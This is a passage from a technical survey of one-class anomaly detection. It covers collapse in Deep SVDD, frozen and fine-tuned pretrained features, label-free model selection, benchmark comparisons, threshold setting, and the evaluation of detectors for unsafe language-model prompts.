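Photographs from other datasets can stand in for anomalies during training. They can also help indirectly, through a network already trained on them for another task. The designer freezes the network's weights and fits the boundary to its outputs. As in kernel SVDD with a fixed kernel, the representations cannot collapse because fitting the boundary does not change them.

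Any frozen network avoids collapse if its outputs already differ between inputs. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses networks whose weights keep their random starting values, and scores tabular data and images by how far their outputs lie from those of normal examples. Pretraining also provides useful features. A network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes already responds to fur, wheels and outlines, which a small network trained on 5,000 pictures of birds may never learn to detect.

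### Simple detectors on frozen features

With the features fixed, the detector only has to describe where the normal representations lie. A nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its average distance to the k closest training examples. A Gaussian fit estimates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the normal representations and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance,

s(x) = √((φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)),

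which measures each direction in units of the normal spread along it. The one-class SVM is another common choice, and some detectors for industrial images fit a normalising flow instead.

The choice between Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour scoring matters when normal data form groups. Suppose one feature records a fan's speed, with training values of −1, 0 and 1 at the low setting and 9, 10 and 11 at the high one. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1. A fan stuck at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most normal score possible, while a healthy fan at 10.5 has a distance of 1.1. Nearest-neighbour scoring with k = 2 gives the stuck fan 4 and the healthy fan 0.5, so it correctly ranks the stuck fan as more anomalous.

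The Gaussian fit stores much less, but its covariance matrix Σ has no inverse unless there are more training images than features. MVTec AD has only 60 training images of toothbrushes, so their feature vectors vary in at most 59 directions. With 2,048 features, the designer has to add a small constant to every variance to make Σ invertible.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared such detectors on the activations of language models. They recorded each model's internal representation at the end of its response and fitted the detectors to about 165,000 safe examples. The unsafe test data were harmful requests, hate speech and adversarial attacks. The table covers the five larger models.

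| Detector | Mean AUC | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Gaussians | 90.3% | 86.1% to 94.2% |
| Single Gaussian (Mahalanobis) | 89.3% | 84.3% to 91.4% |
| One-class SVM | 85.8% | 82.9% to 88.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 49.1% | 38.9% to 66.5% |

Of the four detectors, only Deep SVDD trains a network on top of the activations, and on average it did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues do not examine whether its outputs had collapsed. On three models its AUC was below 50%, which means that its outputs were not constant and that it ranked many inputs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues chose the settings of all four detectors by AUC, which requires unsafe examples, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

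In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) applied a nearest-neighbour detector to image features from a large network pretrained on ImageNet, without further training. The table gives mean AUCs.

| Dataset | Deep SVDD | Improved transformation method | Frozen features, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 50.5% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Aerial photographs (DIOR) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 93.0% |
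| White blood cells | 71.2% | 57.7% | 87.4% |
| MVTec AD | 77.9% | 65.5% | 86.5% |

Part of this lead arises because pretraining had already taught the network about the anomalies. ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog, so the network could already recognise dogs when cats were the normal class. This does not explain the results on blood cells or aerial photographs, where frozen features still led by 16 points or more. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) applies the approach to tables, using representations from a network pretrained to classify tabular data.

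### Collapse returns with fine-tuning

Since the features come from another task, adapting them to the normal data is a natural next step. Reiss and colleagues did this with the one-class Deep SVDD loss, starting from the ImageNet weights and keeping the biases, and the features collapsed again. On one class of CIFAR-100, all test images moved towards the centre during training. The distance of the anomalies from the centre, relative to the average distance of the training images, first rose and then fell, and the AUC rose and fell with it.

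The simplest remedy is to stop training before the AUC falls. Reiss and colleagues stopped after about 2,300 batches of 32 images, which is 15 epochs for a CIFAR-10 class. But no fixed number suits every dataset, and you can't tell from normal data alone when the AUC has peaked. So they also tried saving a copy of the network every five epochs and scoring each new input with all the copies. The detector divides each score by that copy's average score on normal data and keeps the largest ratio. If an anomaly's distances under three copies are 2, 1.5 and 0.01, and the normal averages are 1, 0.25 and 0.01, the ratios are 2, 6 and 1. The detector uses 6, even though the last copy has collapsed.

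Another remedy makes it expensive to change the weights that mattered most for the original task. The technique, elastic weight consolidation, comes from research on networks that learn several tasks in turn. It adds to the loss

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i and θᵢ its current value. The importance Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. With λ = 10⁴, the value they used, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if its importance is 0.01 and only 0.005 if its importance is 0.0001.

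This penalty is finite, so it does not rule out a constant output. Reiss and colleagues say only that it postpones collapse, and it allowed them to train on CIFAR-10 for 7,800 batches. The table gives mean AUCs.

| Dataset | Frozen | Fixed early stopping | Best copy per input | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
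| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| DIOR | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Fine-tuning with early stopping scored 0.7 to 3.7 points higher than the frozen features on four datasets, but 4.1 points lower on cats and dogs, where the network collapsed before the fixed stopping point. Fine-tuning with the weight penalty never did worse than the frozen features, but it did no better on CIFAR-100. Reiss and colleagues found that MVTec AD had too few training images for useful fine-tuning.

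Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 does not need fine-tuning. Whitening the frozen features, which rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, raised the AUC from 92.5% to 94.6%. With the weight penalty, fine-tuning only the last of the network's four blocks gave 94.8%, the last two 96.2% and all four 94.9%. Reiss and colleagues also replaced the sphere training in the original Deep SVDD with whitening of its autoencoder's features, and the AUC was 64.6%, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD. On this benchmark, sphere training therefore risked collapse for almost no gain over whitening, which cannot cause it.

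### Keeping adapted features near the originals

The linear layer that Gui and colleagues train on top of a frozen network can satisfy their angle-based loss by sending every input in the same direction. To prevent this, their method, Constrained Adaptive Projection, adds λ times the average of

1 − cos(z, ẑ) + ‖z − ẑ‖²,

where z is the pretrained representation and ẑ is the layer's output. A layer that leaves the features unchanged makes this term zero. Collapse is therefore a worse solution than doing nothing once λ is large enough to outweigh what collapse saves on the angles.

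On CIFAR-10, the mean AUC was 95.1% with λ = 0, 95.6% with λ = 0.1 and 97.0% with λ = 2. Frozen features without the extra layer scored 96.6%, so adapting the features without the constraint lowered the AUC. With λ = 0 and one class as the normal data, the scores of both normal and anomalous images were practically zero. The high mean AUC at that setting suggests that much of the ranking was preserved as the scores shrank, as it was in the network with one weight and one bias.

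With the constraint, the layer gained 0.4 or 0.5 points on each of four datasets. Gui and colleagues chose λ using such test results, so even that small gain may be overstated. At λ = 100 the layer can hardly change the features, yet the AUC stayed at 97.0%. This suggests that some of the gain comes from how their method combines neighbours, not from adapting the features.

### When the features hide the anomaly

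Any detector on a frozen network, including the flows on pretrained features, misses anomalies that the network does not distinguish from normal inputs. If the network describes too many properties, the relevant one is hard to pick out from the rest.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove this for normal data from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and anomalies shifted by Δ along one of them. For large d, the detection rate of a density detector exceeds its false-alarm rate by only about

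Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd),

where y sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for 5%. The advantage over random flagging therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Take the earlier fault that shifts one measurement by 4 standard deviations. At 5% false alarms, the detector catches about 30% of such faults when there are 100 measurements, 10% when there are 1,000 and 6% when there are 10,000. Mahalanobis distance does not help, because the irrelevant measurements already have the same spread as the relevant one.

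One example with real data is PIMA, a set of diabetes records with eight measurements per patient. When the measurements were added one at a time, starting with the most relevant, nearest-neighbour detection improved up to the fourth and declined with each one after that.

They then tested frozen ImageNet features on images of cars and faces, where the normal images all have the same value of one property, such as facial expression. To measure how much information the features contain about that property, they trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies.

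| Property that differs | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Camera elevation | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Person's identity | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Facial expression | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| Beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% |

The classifier's lead is unsurprising because it was trained on the same kind of anomaly it was tested on. Its results still show that the features encode beard style, which a nearest-neighbour detector weights no more heavily than background or pose.

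Fine-tuning with the *PANDA* method did not fix this. The AUC for expression was still 57.2%, and for beard style it rose only to 58.9%. By the reasoning behind Deep SVDD, fine-tuning should have helped, because pulling together faces that share only an expression should leave expression as the dominant feature. Expression labels helped more. In a setting where the normal faces had several expressions, fine-tuning the network to classify those expressions raised the AUC from 54.7% to 70.8%, while fine-tuning it to classify identity gave 55.3%.

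Based on these findings, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) recommends using the smallest set of properties that includes the anomalous one. A user who does not know in advance which property will be anomalous has to guess which set to use.

Strong features can also worsen a detector that relies on a network failing on anomalies. When Reiss and colleagues started the improved transformation method from pretrained weights, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. Pretraining had made the network better at recognising how anomalous images were rotated, which narrowed the gap between them and normal images.

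Features may describe the setting more than the behaviour in it. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) applies off-the-shelf features to surveillance video. When the normal footage came from the same dataset as the test footage, nearest neighbours reached an AUC of 70.7% and a Gaussian fit 70.4%. When it came from a different dataset, they fell to 50.5% and 49.7%, which is about chance, so neither detector could distinguish unusual events from normal ones in an unfamiliar setting.

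### Modelling safe prompts

Anomaly detectors for text can use frozen features from embedding networks, which map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. Ganguly and colleagues' detector T3, named after their paper *Trust The Typical*, works in four steps.

1. Pass the safe training prompts through three frozen embedding networks and scale every output to length 1.
2. Around each safe prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest safe neighbour. For a new prompt, record whether it falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
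3. Around the new prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. Record whether this ball contains any safe training prompt, and what share of them.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, and flag new prompts whose numbers are improbable.

Using twelve numbers instead of the thousand or so in a single embedding reduces the dilution that Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen describe. But the third step makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in its batch. In a batch full of similar attacks, each attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and contains no safe prompts. A lone attack among ordinary prompts may get a much larger ball.

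The 18 benchmarks span several languages and include toxic posts, hate speech, jailbreaks, harmful instructions, policy violations in specialised fields, and harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse.

The false-positive rates that Ganguly and colleagues report do not fit their definition, which is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. One test had 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, and its rate of 4.35% equals 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another had 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, and its rate of 22.17% equals 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The rates therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts the detector misses, presumably with the threshold set to accept 95% of safe ones, as is common in this field. If so, the 2.0% for OffensEval means that the detector misses 2.0% of harmful prompts when it wrongly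 flags 5% of safe ones.

The table shows the SVM version of T3 on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUC | Reported error rate | Best competitor's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 92.1% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 97.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 89.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | 81.0% | 58.5% | 88.9% |
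| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% |

T3 does very well on abusive posts but poorly on most harmful requests, where classifiers trained on harmful examples beat it. Its advantage on OffensEval is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. That comparison is with the classifier DuoGuard, which had 75.2%, while Google's Perspective API had 51.7% in the same test.

Two further experiments weaken the results. Using only the numbers from the second step, which do not depend on the batch, gave error rates of 21% to 35% in four tests, against 0.1% to 1.6% for the full method. In a comparison that used larger embedding networks, error rates on the six toxicity benchmarks were 13% to 46%, up from 2% to 21% in the main experiment.

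### Harmful text that looks ordinary

T3 works only if the concentration assumption holds in embedding space. Ganguly and colleagues tested this more directly by applying plain nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings. Nearest neighbours had an AUC of 42.5% on AdvBench and 22.1% on BeaverTails, and Mahalanobis distance had 27.2% and 25.2%. These are all below 50%, so harmful requests tended to lie closer to the safe training data than new safe prompts did. This is probably because the harmful requests are short, grammatical questions in plain English, whereas safe prompts include code, lists and odd assignments.

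No detector helps when the two kinds of text are nearly the same. On pairs of chatbot responses where people had preferred one and rejected the other, T3 and all its competitors scored about 50%. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to abusive language in the preferred responses as well. T3 did better in a small test, catching nearly all of 46 jailbreaks disguised as a student's questions, with an AUC of 98%.

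### Harmless text that looks unusual

The SVM version of T3 had AUCs from 97.7% to 98.2% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, although Ganguly and colleagues describe the training prompts as English. On a second collection, which adds Arabic, the mixture version had AUCs from 94.7% to 96.0%. But these collections supplied only the harmful prompts. The safe ones came from the same source as the training data, so a detector that flagged everything not written in English would have done just as well in every other language. The tests therefore don't show whether T3 would accept a harmless question in Korean.

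The same doubt applies to the results in specialised fields. T3 reached an AUC above 99% on policy violations in computer code and in human resources, but the safe prompts were general ones, so T3 could have detected the violations by topic alone. One benchmark does consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but T3 was trained on 3,500 of them, so they were not unusual relative to its training data.

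Chen and colleagues did test their detectors, which are designed to ignore irrelevant features, on harmless text of an unfamiliar kind. A sparse autoencoder trained on safe activations represents each one with 16,384 features, about a hundred of which are active. The simpler detector groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, keeps the features that are active most often and scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Dropping the other features raised the AUC by 9 and 12 points on the two largest models and changed it by at most 1.4 points on the other four.

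The detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar safe text. On two harmless collections absent from training, one of everyday sentence completions and one of helpful conversations, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the text, depending on the language model. When the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar harmless text, its AUC for separating harmless from unsafe text was between 26.5% and 75.0%.

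The unsafe examples also violated the other half of the assumption, that anomalies are not concentrated. Half of them fell into 2 to 9 clusters, and on every model these differed from the clusters that held most of the unfamiliar harmless text. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data, which still meant about 3,100 unsafe examples. The AUC rose to at least 96.2%, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test, so the experiment does not show how the detector would score harmless text from other sources.

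## Comparing the remedies on equal terms

Chen and colleagues needed labelled examples to rescale their scores, and they reported how many. Many other one-class results depend on labels less visibly, because researchers used anomalies to choose the detector's settings. Most of the gains described so far also come from the papers that proposed the methods.

### Settings chosen with the help of anomalies

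Training Deep SVDD requires choosing a learning rate, layer sizes, a weight-decay constant and a number of epochs. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) lists two values for each of six settings, including 100 or 250 epochs, which gives 64 detectors. A researcher with labelled anomalies can train all 64 and keep the best, but an engineer who has only healthy recordings must pick one without knowing how good it is.

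Chong and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose the best epoch. In their tests with altered images, half of the validation images were anomalies. In their one-vs-rest test, the validation anomalies came from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. In the 2018 Deep SVDD paper, labelled anomalies instead helped a competing method, kernel SVDD.

Choosing the best epoch raises the score even if training makes no progress. If the AUC fluctuates independently from epoch to epoch around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 30 epochs averages about 74%.

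The effect can be much larger for a method that collapses late in training, because the AUC may rise for a while and then fall towards 50%. Picking the best epoch hides the collapse, as in the tests of Chong and colleagues at high learning rates. A user with only normal data cannot identify that epoch.

Some settings matter less, such as the weight η of the labelled data in Deep SAD. Ruff and colleagues varied η from 0.01 to 100, with 10% contamination, and found the AUC fairly stable.

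A compromise is to use labels for tuning but keep one configuration of each detector across all datasets. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compares 13 detectors this way, choosing the configuration of each with the best mean AUC. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) removes anomalies from the training data of its one-class detectors but uses labels to choose their settings, and describes them as "not truly unsupervised".

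### Choosing a model from normal data

A selection criterion that needs no labels would solve the problem, but *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven and found none practically useful. The study covered 39 detection tasks, with 297 candidate models built from eight detectors. The selected models were only about as good as a state-of-the-art detector with random settings.

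A natural criterion for choosing between models can favour collapse. *ADAMM* (2023), a detector for graphs with several centres, selects the model whose training examples lie closest to their centres. For Deep SVDD, this means choosing the lowest training loss. In the earlier one-weight example, that rule would select the constant network, with a loss of 0, over the working detector, with a loss of 0.143. Reconstruction error, one of the criteria that *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) reviews for detectors of faulty car sounds, has a similar weakness, because a network that copies every input perfectly gets the best value but detects nothing.

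Other criteria use the distribution of the scores. *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pre-trained Time-series Model* (2026) selects settings by the "expected anomaly gap", which it computes from the highest tenth of the training scores. Labelled faults were available, but the researchers kept them out of the validation set to keep the detector from specialising too much in known faults.

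*Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) measures the gain from using such criteria to choose among nearest-neighbour detectors on frozen features, with data from the DCASE challenges of 2022 to 2025. Choosing with labelled anomalies beat a random choice by 3.58 points, and choosing by the variance of the scores on normal clips beat it by 2.40. Criteria that used pseudo-anomalies did better than the variance, and the best of them beat the choice made with labels. However, frozen features cannot collapse, whereas in Deep SVDD, choosing the detector with less variable scores would select a collapsed network.

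Another approach learns the criterion from old labelled datasets. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) trains a function to predict how well a detector will perform on a new task, and reports that this beat eight other selection methods on 35 datasets. The predictions depend on new tasks resembling old ones. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues judge in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) that existing selection methods bring limited benefit.

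### Benchmarks with one protocol for all methods

The best-known independent comparison is *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022). It ran 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables, with default settings and three runs for most of them. No detector was statistically better than all the others, and Deep SVDD did worse than many simple methods. It came last on a set of credit-card transactions, with an AUC of 65.0% against 95.0% for the best detector, but first on a set of satellite measurements, with 63.6%. Han and colleagues attribute the poor results to the number of settings, which are hard to tune without labels.

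The best detector depended on the kind of anomaly. The nearest-neighbour method did best on artificial anomalies scattered far from the normal data. Local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, did best on anomalies that were unusual only compared with nearby points.

Two studies from 2025 trained detectors on clean data. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller, 2025) compared its own detector with 19 existing ones on 121 datasets, and nearest neighbours and LOF had the best average ranks. Röchner and colleagues tested a trivial rule that scores an input by the share of its measurements outside the middle 90% of the training values. On the ADBench data it ranked slightly ahead of Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM, though the differences were not statistically significant. But the rule cannot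 detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, so a good average over many datasets can hide an obvious defect.

The most recent comparison is in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, where Bershtman and Cohen ran 18 methods on 47 datasets with five random seeds. They did not tune any method to individual datasets. They also corrected a flaw in ADBench's code, which duplicates examples in small datasets before splitting them into training and test sets, so most of their test examples also appear in the training data. The table gives mean AUCs and mean ranks among the 18 methods. In the contaminated setting, the training data include anomalies at the same rate as in the dataset.

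| Detector | AUC, clean | Rank, clean | AUC, contaminated | Rank, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS (fine-tuned features) | 85.9% | 4.9 | 80.0% | 5.9 |
| ZEN (frozen features) | 85.2% | 5.6 | 79.7% | 6.0 |
| Nearest neighbours on the raw data | 85.1% | 4.4 | 73.9% | 7.8 |
| LOF | 82.9% | 6.2 | 65.4% | 11.8 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 8.4 | 76.4% | 7.2 |
| One-class SVM | 75.6% | 10.8 | 70.1% | 11.4 |
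| Deep SVDD | 74.7% | 11.8 | 70.9% | 11.4 |

On clean data, Deep SVDD scores more than ten points below plain nearest neighbours. Klüttermann and colleagues note that benchmark tables often have few columns and many rows, which suits distance-based methods, so the gap may be smaller on harder data. But nearest neighbours on pretrained features also beat Deep SVDD on images in the *PANDA* experiments.

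Bershtman and Cohen propose ZEN, which applies nearest neighbours to features from a network pretrained on artificial tables, and FOCUS, which fine-tunes that network with a Deep SVDD loss. To reduce the risk of collapse, FOCUS trains for exactly two epochs on every dataset and averages the weights saved after each epoch. This fixed schedule needs no labels. The fine-tuning adds only 0.7 points on clean data and 0.3 on contaminated data, so most of FOCUS's lead over Deep SVDD comes from the pretrained features and how it scores them.

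None of these benchmarks includes Deep SVDD with the noise or variance term, or with a decoder. The evidence that these versions improve on Deep SVDD comes from the original papers and from comparisons in papers on rival methods. In Chong and colleagues' tests, a one-class SVM on pretrained features beat all four versions of Deep SVDD on one-vs-rest, which gives no reason to expect the regularised versions to rank much higher.

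DEAN, the detector of Klüttermann and colleagues, contains a remedy for collapse. It trains 100 small networks to output 1 for normal data, with biases in every layer except the last. Each network can still learn a constant, but the combined score averages the ninth power of each network's deviation from its mean output on the training data, so a collapsed network adds practically nothing. The method fails only if most of the networks collapse or learn the wrong features. DEAN ranked slightly behind nearest neighbours and LOF overall, and first on the larger half of the datasets.

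Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. Over ten runs per dataset, DEAN's results varied less than those of Deep SVDD and the autoencoder. Some published spreads are very large, as *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* reports for the original CFlow detector.

Comparisons can also mix methods trained on different kinds of data. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) marks in its results which competitors trained on normal data alone and which used outliers. Its own method reaches an AUC of 97.7% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 but trains with anomalies, so these figures are not comparable with Deep SVDD's 64.8%.

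### What a one-vs-rest AUC leaves out

The one-vs-rest protocol usually has one normal class, while a factory camera or a chatbot receives many kinds of normal input. When Chong and colleagues pooled all classes as normal and used altered pictures as anomalies, the methods ranked differently. An isolation forest on compressed pixels scored 54.5% on CIFAR-10 one-vs-rest, 13 points below Deep SVDD. When the anomalies were photographs with 8 × 8 shuffled blocks, it scored 82.8%, ahead of Deep SVDD (80.6%) and both regularised versions.

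Deep SVDD also did worse than nearest neighbours at detecting subtle defects. Klüttermann and colleagues compared them on the MVTec AD categories, using features from a pretrained network. Deep SVDD's AUC was 62% on cables and 78% on zippers, against 81% and 87% for nearest neighbours. On carpets and wood the difference was only 3 points.

The AUC also averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which would be useless in practice. In ADBench's credit-card data, for example, only 492 of the 284,807 transactions (0.17%) are fraudulent. Two detectors could both have an AUC of 95% on these data. Detector A's scores follow a standard Gaussian for normal transactions and the same Gaussian shifted upwards by 2.33 for frauds. Detector B ranks 90% of frauds above every normal transaction and cannot distinguish the other 10% from normal ones.

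| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Frauds A catches | Share of A's alarms that are fraud | Frauds B catches | Share of B's alarms that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,216 | 370 | 2.5% | 445 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2,843 | 246 | 8.0% | 443 | 13.5% |
| 0.1% | 284 | 109 | 27.7% | 443 | 60.9% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, more than nine in ten of A's alarms are false, although its AUC would be considered excellent. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, B catches four times as many frauds as A, even though their AUCs are indistinguishable.

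A CIFAR-10 one-vs-rest test hides this problem because it has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises only 50 false alarms. The test is also too small to measure low rates, since a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single image. MVTec AD has about 31 defect-free test images per category, which is too few to measure even a 1% rate.

Some researchers also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are genuine as the threshold falls. Röchner and colleagues recommend it where false alarms are costly. But it depends on how common anomalies are. When Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies in their data, this measure rose while the AUC fell. A test set with 5% anomalies therefore makes a detector look better than it would on transactions with 0.17% anomalies.

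### Anomalies in the training data

SVDD's parameter ν limits the share of training examples outside the boundary, which gives some protection against contamination. Suppose healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian, the centre is fixed at 0 and ν = 0.05. The next table shows where the boundary settles when there are many training examples and all faults give the same reading.

| Faults in the training data | Boundary | Healthy readings flagged | Faults flagged |
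|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.96 | 5% | |
| 3%, reading 6 | ±2.3 | 2.1% | All |
| 10%, reading 6 | ±6 | Almost none | None |
| 3%, reading 1 | ±1.95 | 5.2% | None |

With ν set to 5%, the boundary can exclude faults that lie far from the healthy readings and make up less than 5% of the training data. Even then it moves outwards, because the faults take up part of the 5% that can be left outside. Once faults exceed 5%, the boundary jumps outwards to include them. No value of ν helps with faults that look like ordinary healthy readings.

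This calculation assumes fixed features. Deep SVDD also changes the features to reduce the penalty on outlying examples, which works against the tolerance. In the second row of the table, 3 of every 5 examples outside the boundary are faults, and because they lie so far out, they account for about 96% of the soft-boundary penalty. The one-class version has no tolerance, and the faults account for about 53% of its loss. In both versions, training therefore strongly favours mapping the faults closer to the centre. Its success depends on whether the network can do this without pushing healthy readings out.

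In the comparison by Bershtman and Cohen, contamination lowered the score of nearest neighbours by 11 points and LOF by more than 17, but Deep SVDD by only about 4 and the isolation forest by about 3. Nearest-neighbour methods lose more because a single anomaly in the training data makes similar anomalies look normal. Even so, Deep SVDD still scored three points lower than nearest neighbours. The two settings use different test sets, and half of the ADBench datasets have at least 5% anomalies, so these figures don't show how much a few faulty clips in a thousand would lower the scores.

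Han and colleagues tested heavier contamination by including up to six copies of each anomaly in both the training and the test data. In a dataset with 5% anomalies, six copies of each raise the share to 24%. The median AUC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16.4%, while that of methods trained with labels hardly changed.

A remedy that needs no labels is to give isolated training examples less weight. ZEN gives each training example a weight exp(−λâ), where â measures how far the example lies from its own neighbours, and divides every distance to that example by its weight. With λ = 1 and â = 2, the weight is 0.135, so the distance from a test input to this example is multiplied by 7.4. The plain nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features reached 74.1% on contaminated data. Two changes to how the features are extracted added 2.8 points, and the weights account for the remaining gain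 of about 2.8. But several similar faults in the training data would be close neighbours of one another and could keep high weights.

### Setting the threshold

Setting a threshold requires only normal data, unlike choosing a model. In their radar study, Pinsolle and colleagues set the threshold the same way for kernel SVDD and Deep SVDD.

1. Train the detector on 5,000 simulated signals without a target.
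2. Compute the distance from the centre for 5,000 new signals without a target.
3. Choose the value that 1% of these distances exceed, which means 50 of them.
4. Report a target whenever a signal's distance is above that value.

The second set has to be separate because training pulls the examples it uses towards the centre, which makes their distances too small. With this threshold, Deep SVDD performed about as well against the standard detectors as kernel SVDD did. In the less regular clutter, it outperformed them once the signal was about 11 decibels stronger than the noise.

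The size of the held-out set determines how reliable the threshold is. If n held-out scores and one new normal score come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the k-th largest held-out score is therefore

k / (n + 1).

With n = 5,000 and k = 50, the average rate is 1.0%. For 95% of held-out sets, the actual rate lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Using the largest score from 99 held-out clips as the threshold also gives 1% on average, but the 95% range is 0.03% to 3.7%. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 clips. These figures hold only while new normal inputs resemble the held-out ones, so a change of microphone or season requires a new threshold.

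The right false-alarm rate is still no evidence that a detector works, since a network that ranks inputs at random would reach it too.

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) addresses the related problem of testing whether a flagged input really differs from normal data. An ordinary statistical test ignores that the detector picked the input because it looked unusual, so it gives too many significant results, as happened on tabular data from several fields. The paper's method corrects for this selection.

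### The remedies side by side

A remedy that excludes a constant output can still produce features that miss the relevant anomalies.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Does it exclude a constant output? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases, fixed centre | A network without biases can describe the normal data | Yes, but outputs can come close to constant | Less flexible network |
| Random labels | Noise in training keeps representations apart | No | Extra layer and number of labels to choose |
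| Variance floor | The variation it preserves is useful for detection | Only if its weight is high enough | Threshold and weight to choose; can hinder learning |
| Slope limit with scaled inputs | Anomalies lower the output | Not in theory | Extra gradient computation |
| Decoder | Information needed to rebuild inputs also reveals anomalies | Only if reconstruction carries enough weight | Second network and a balance to set |
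| Flow with constant determinant | Anomalies have low density in the chosen features | Yes | As many outputs as inputs; cannot fit every distribution |
| Artificial or borrowed anomalies | Real anomalies differ from normal data in similar ways | A constant is no longer the best solution if the network can separate the two groups | Stand-ins to find or generate |
| A few labelled anomalies | Future anomalies resemble the known ones, at least partly | Only if there are enough labels | Labelling; possible bias towards known faults |
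| Frozen pretrained features | The features already separate anomalies from normal data | Yes, if the frozen outputs differ | Large pretrained network; no adaptation |
| Fine-tuning with early stopping or a weight penalty | A little training improves the pretrained features | No, it only delays collapse | Stopping time or penalty weight to choose |
| Ensemble of small networks | Most of the networks do not collapse | No, but collapsed members add almost nothing | Around 100 networks to train |
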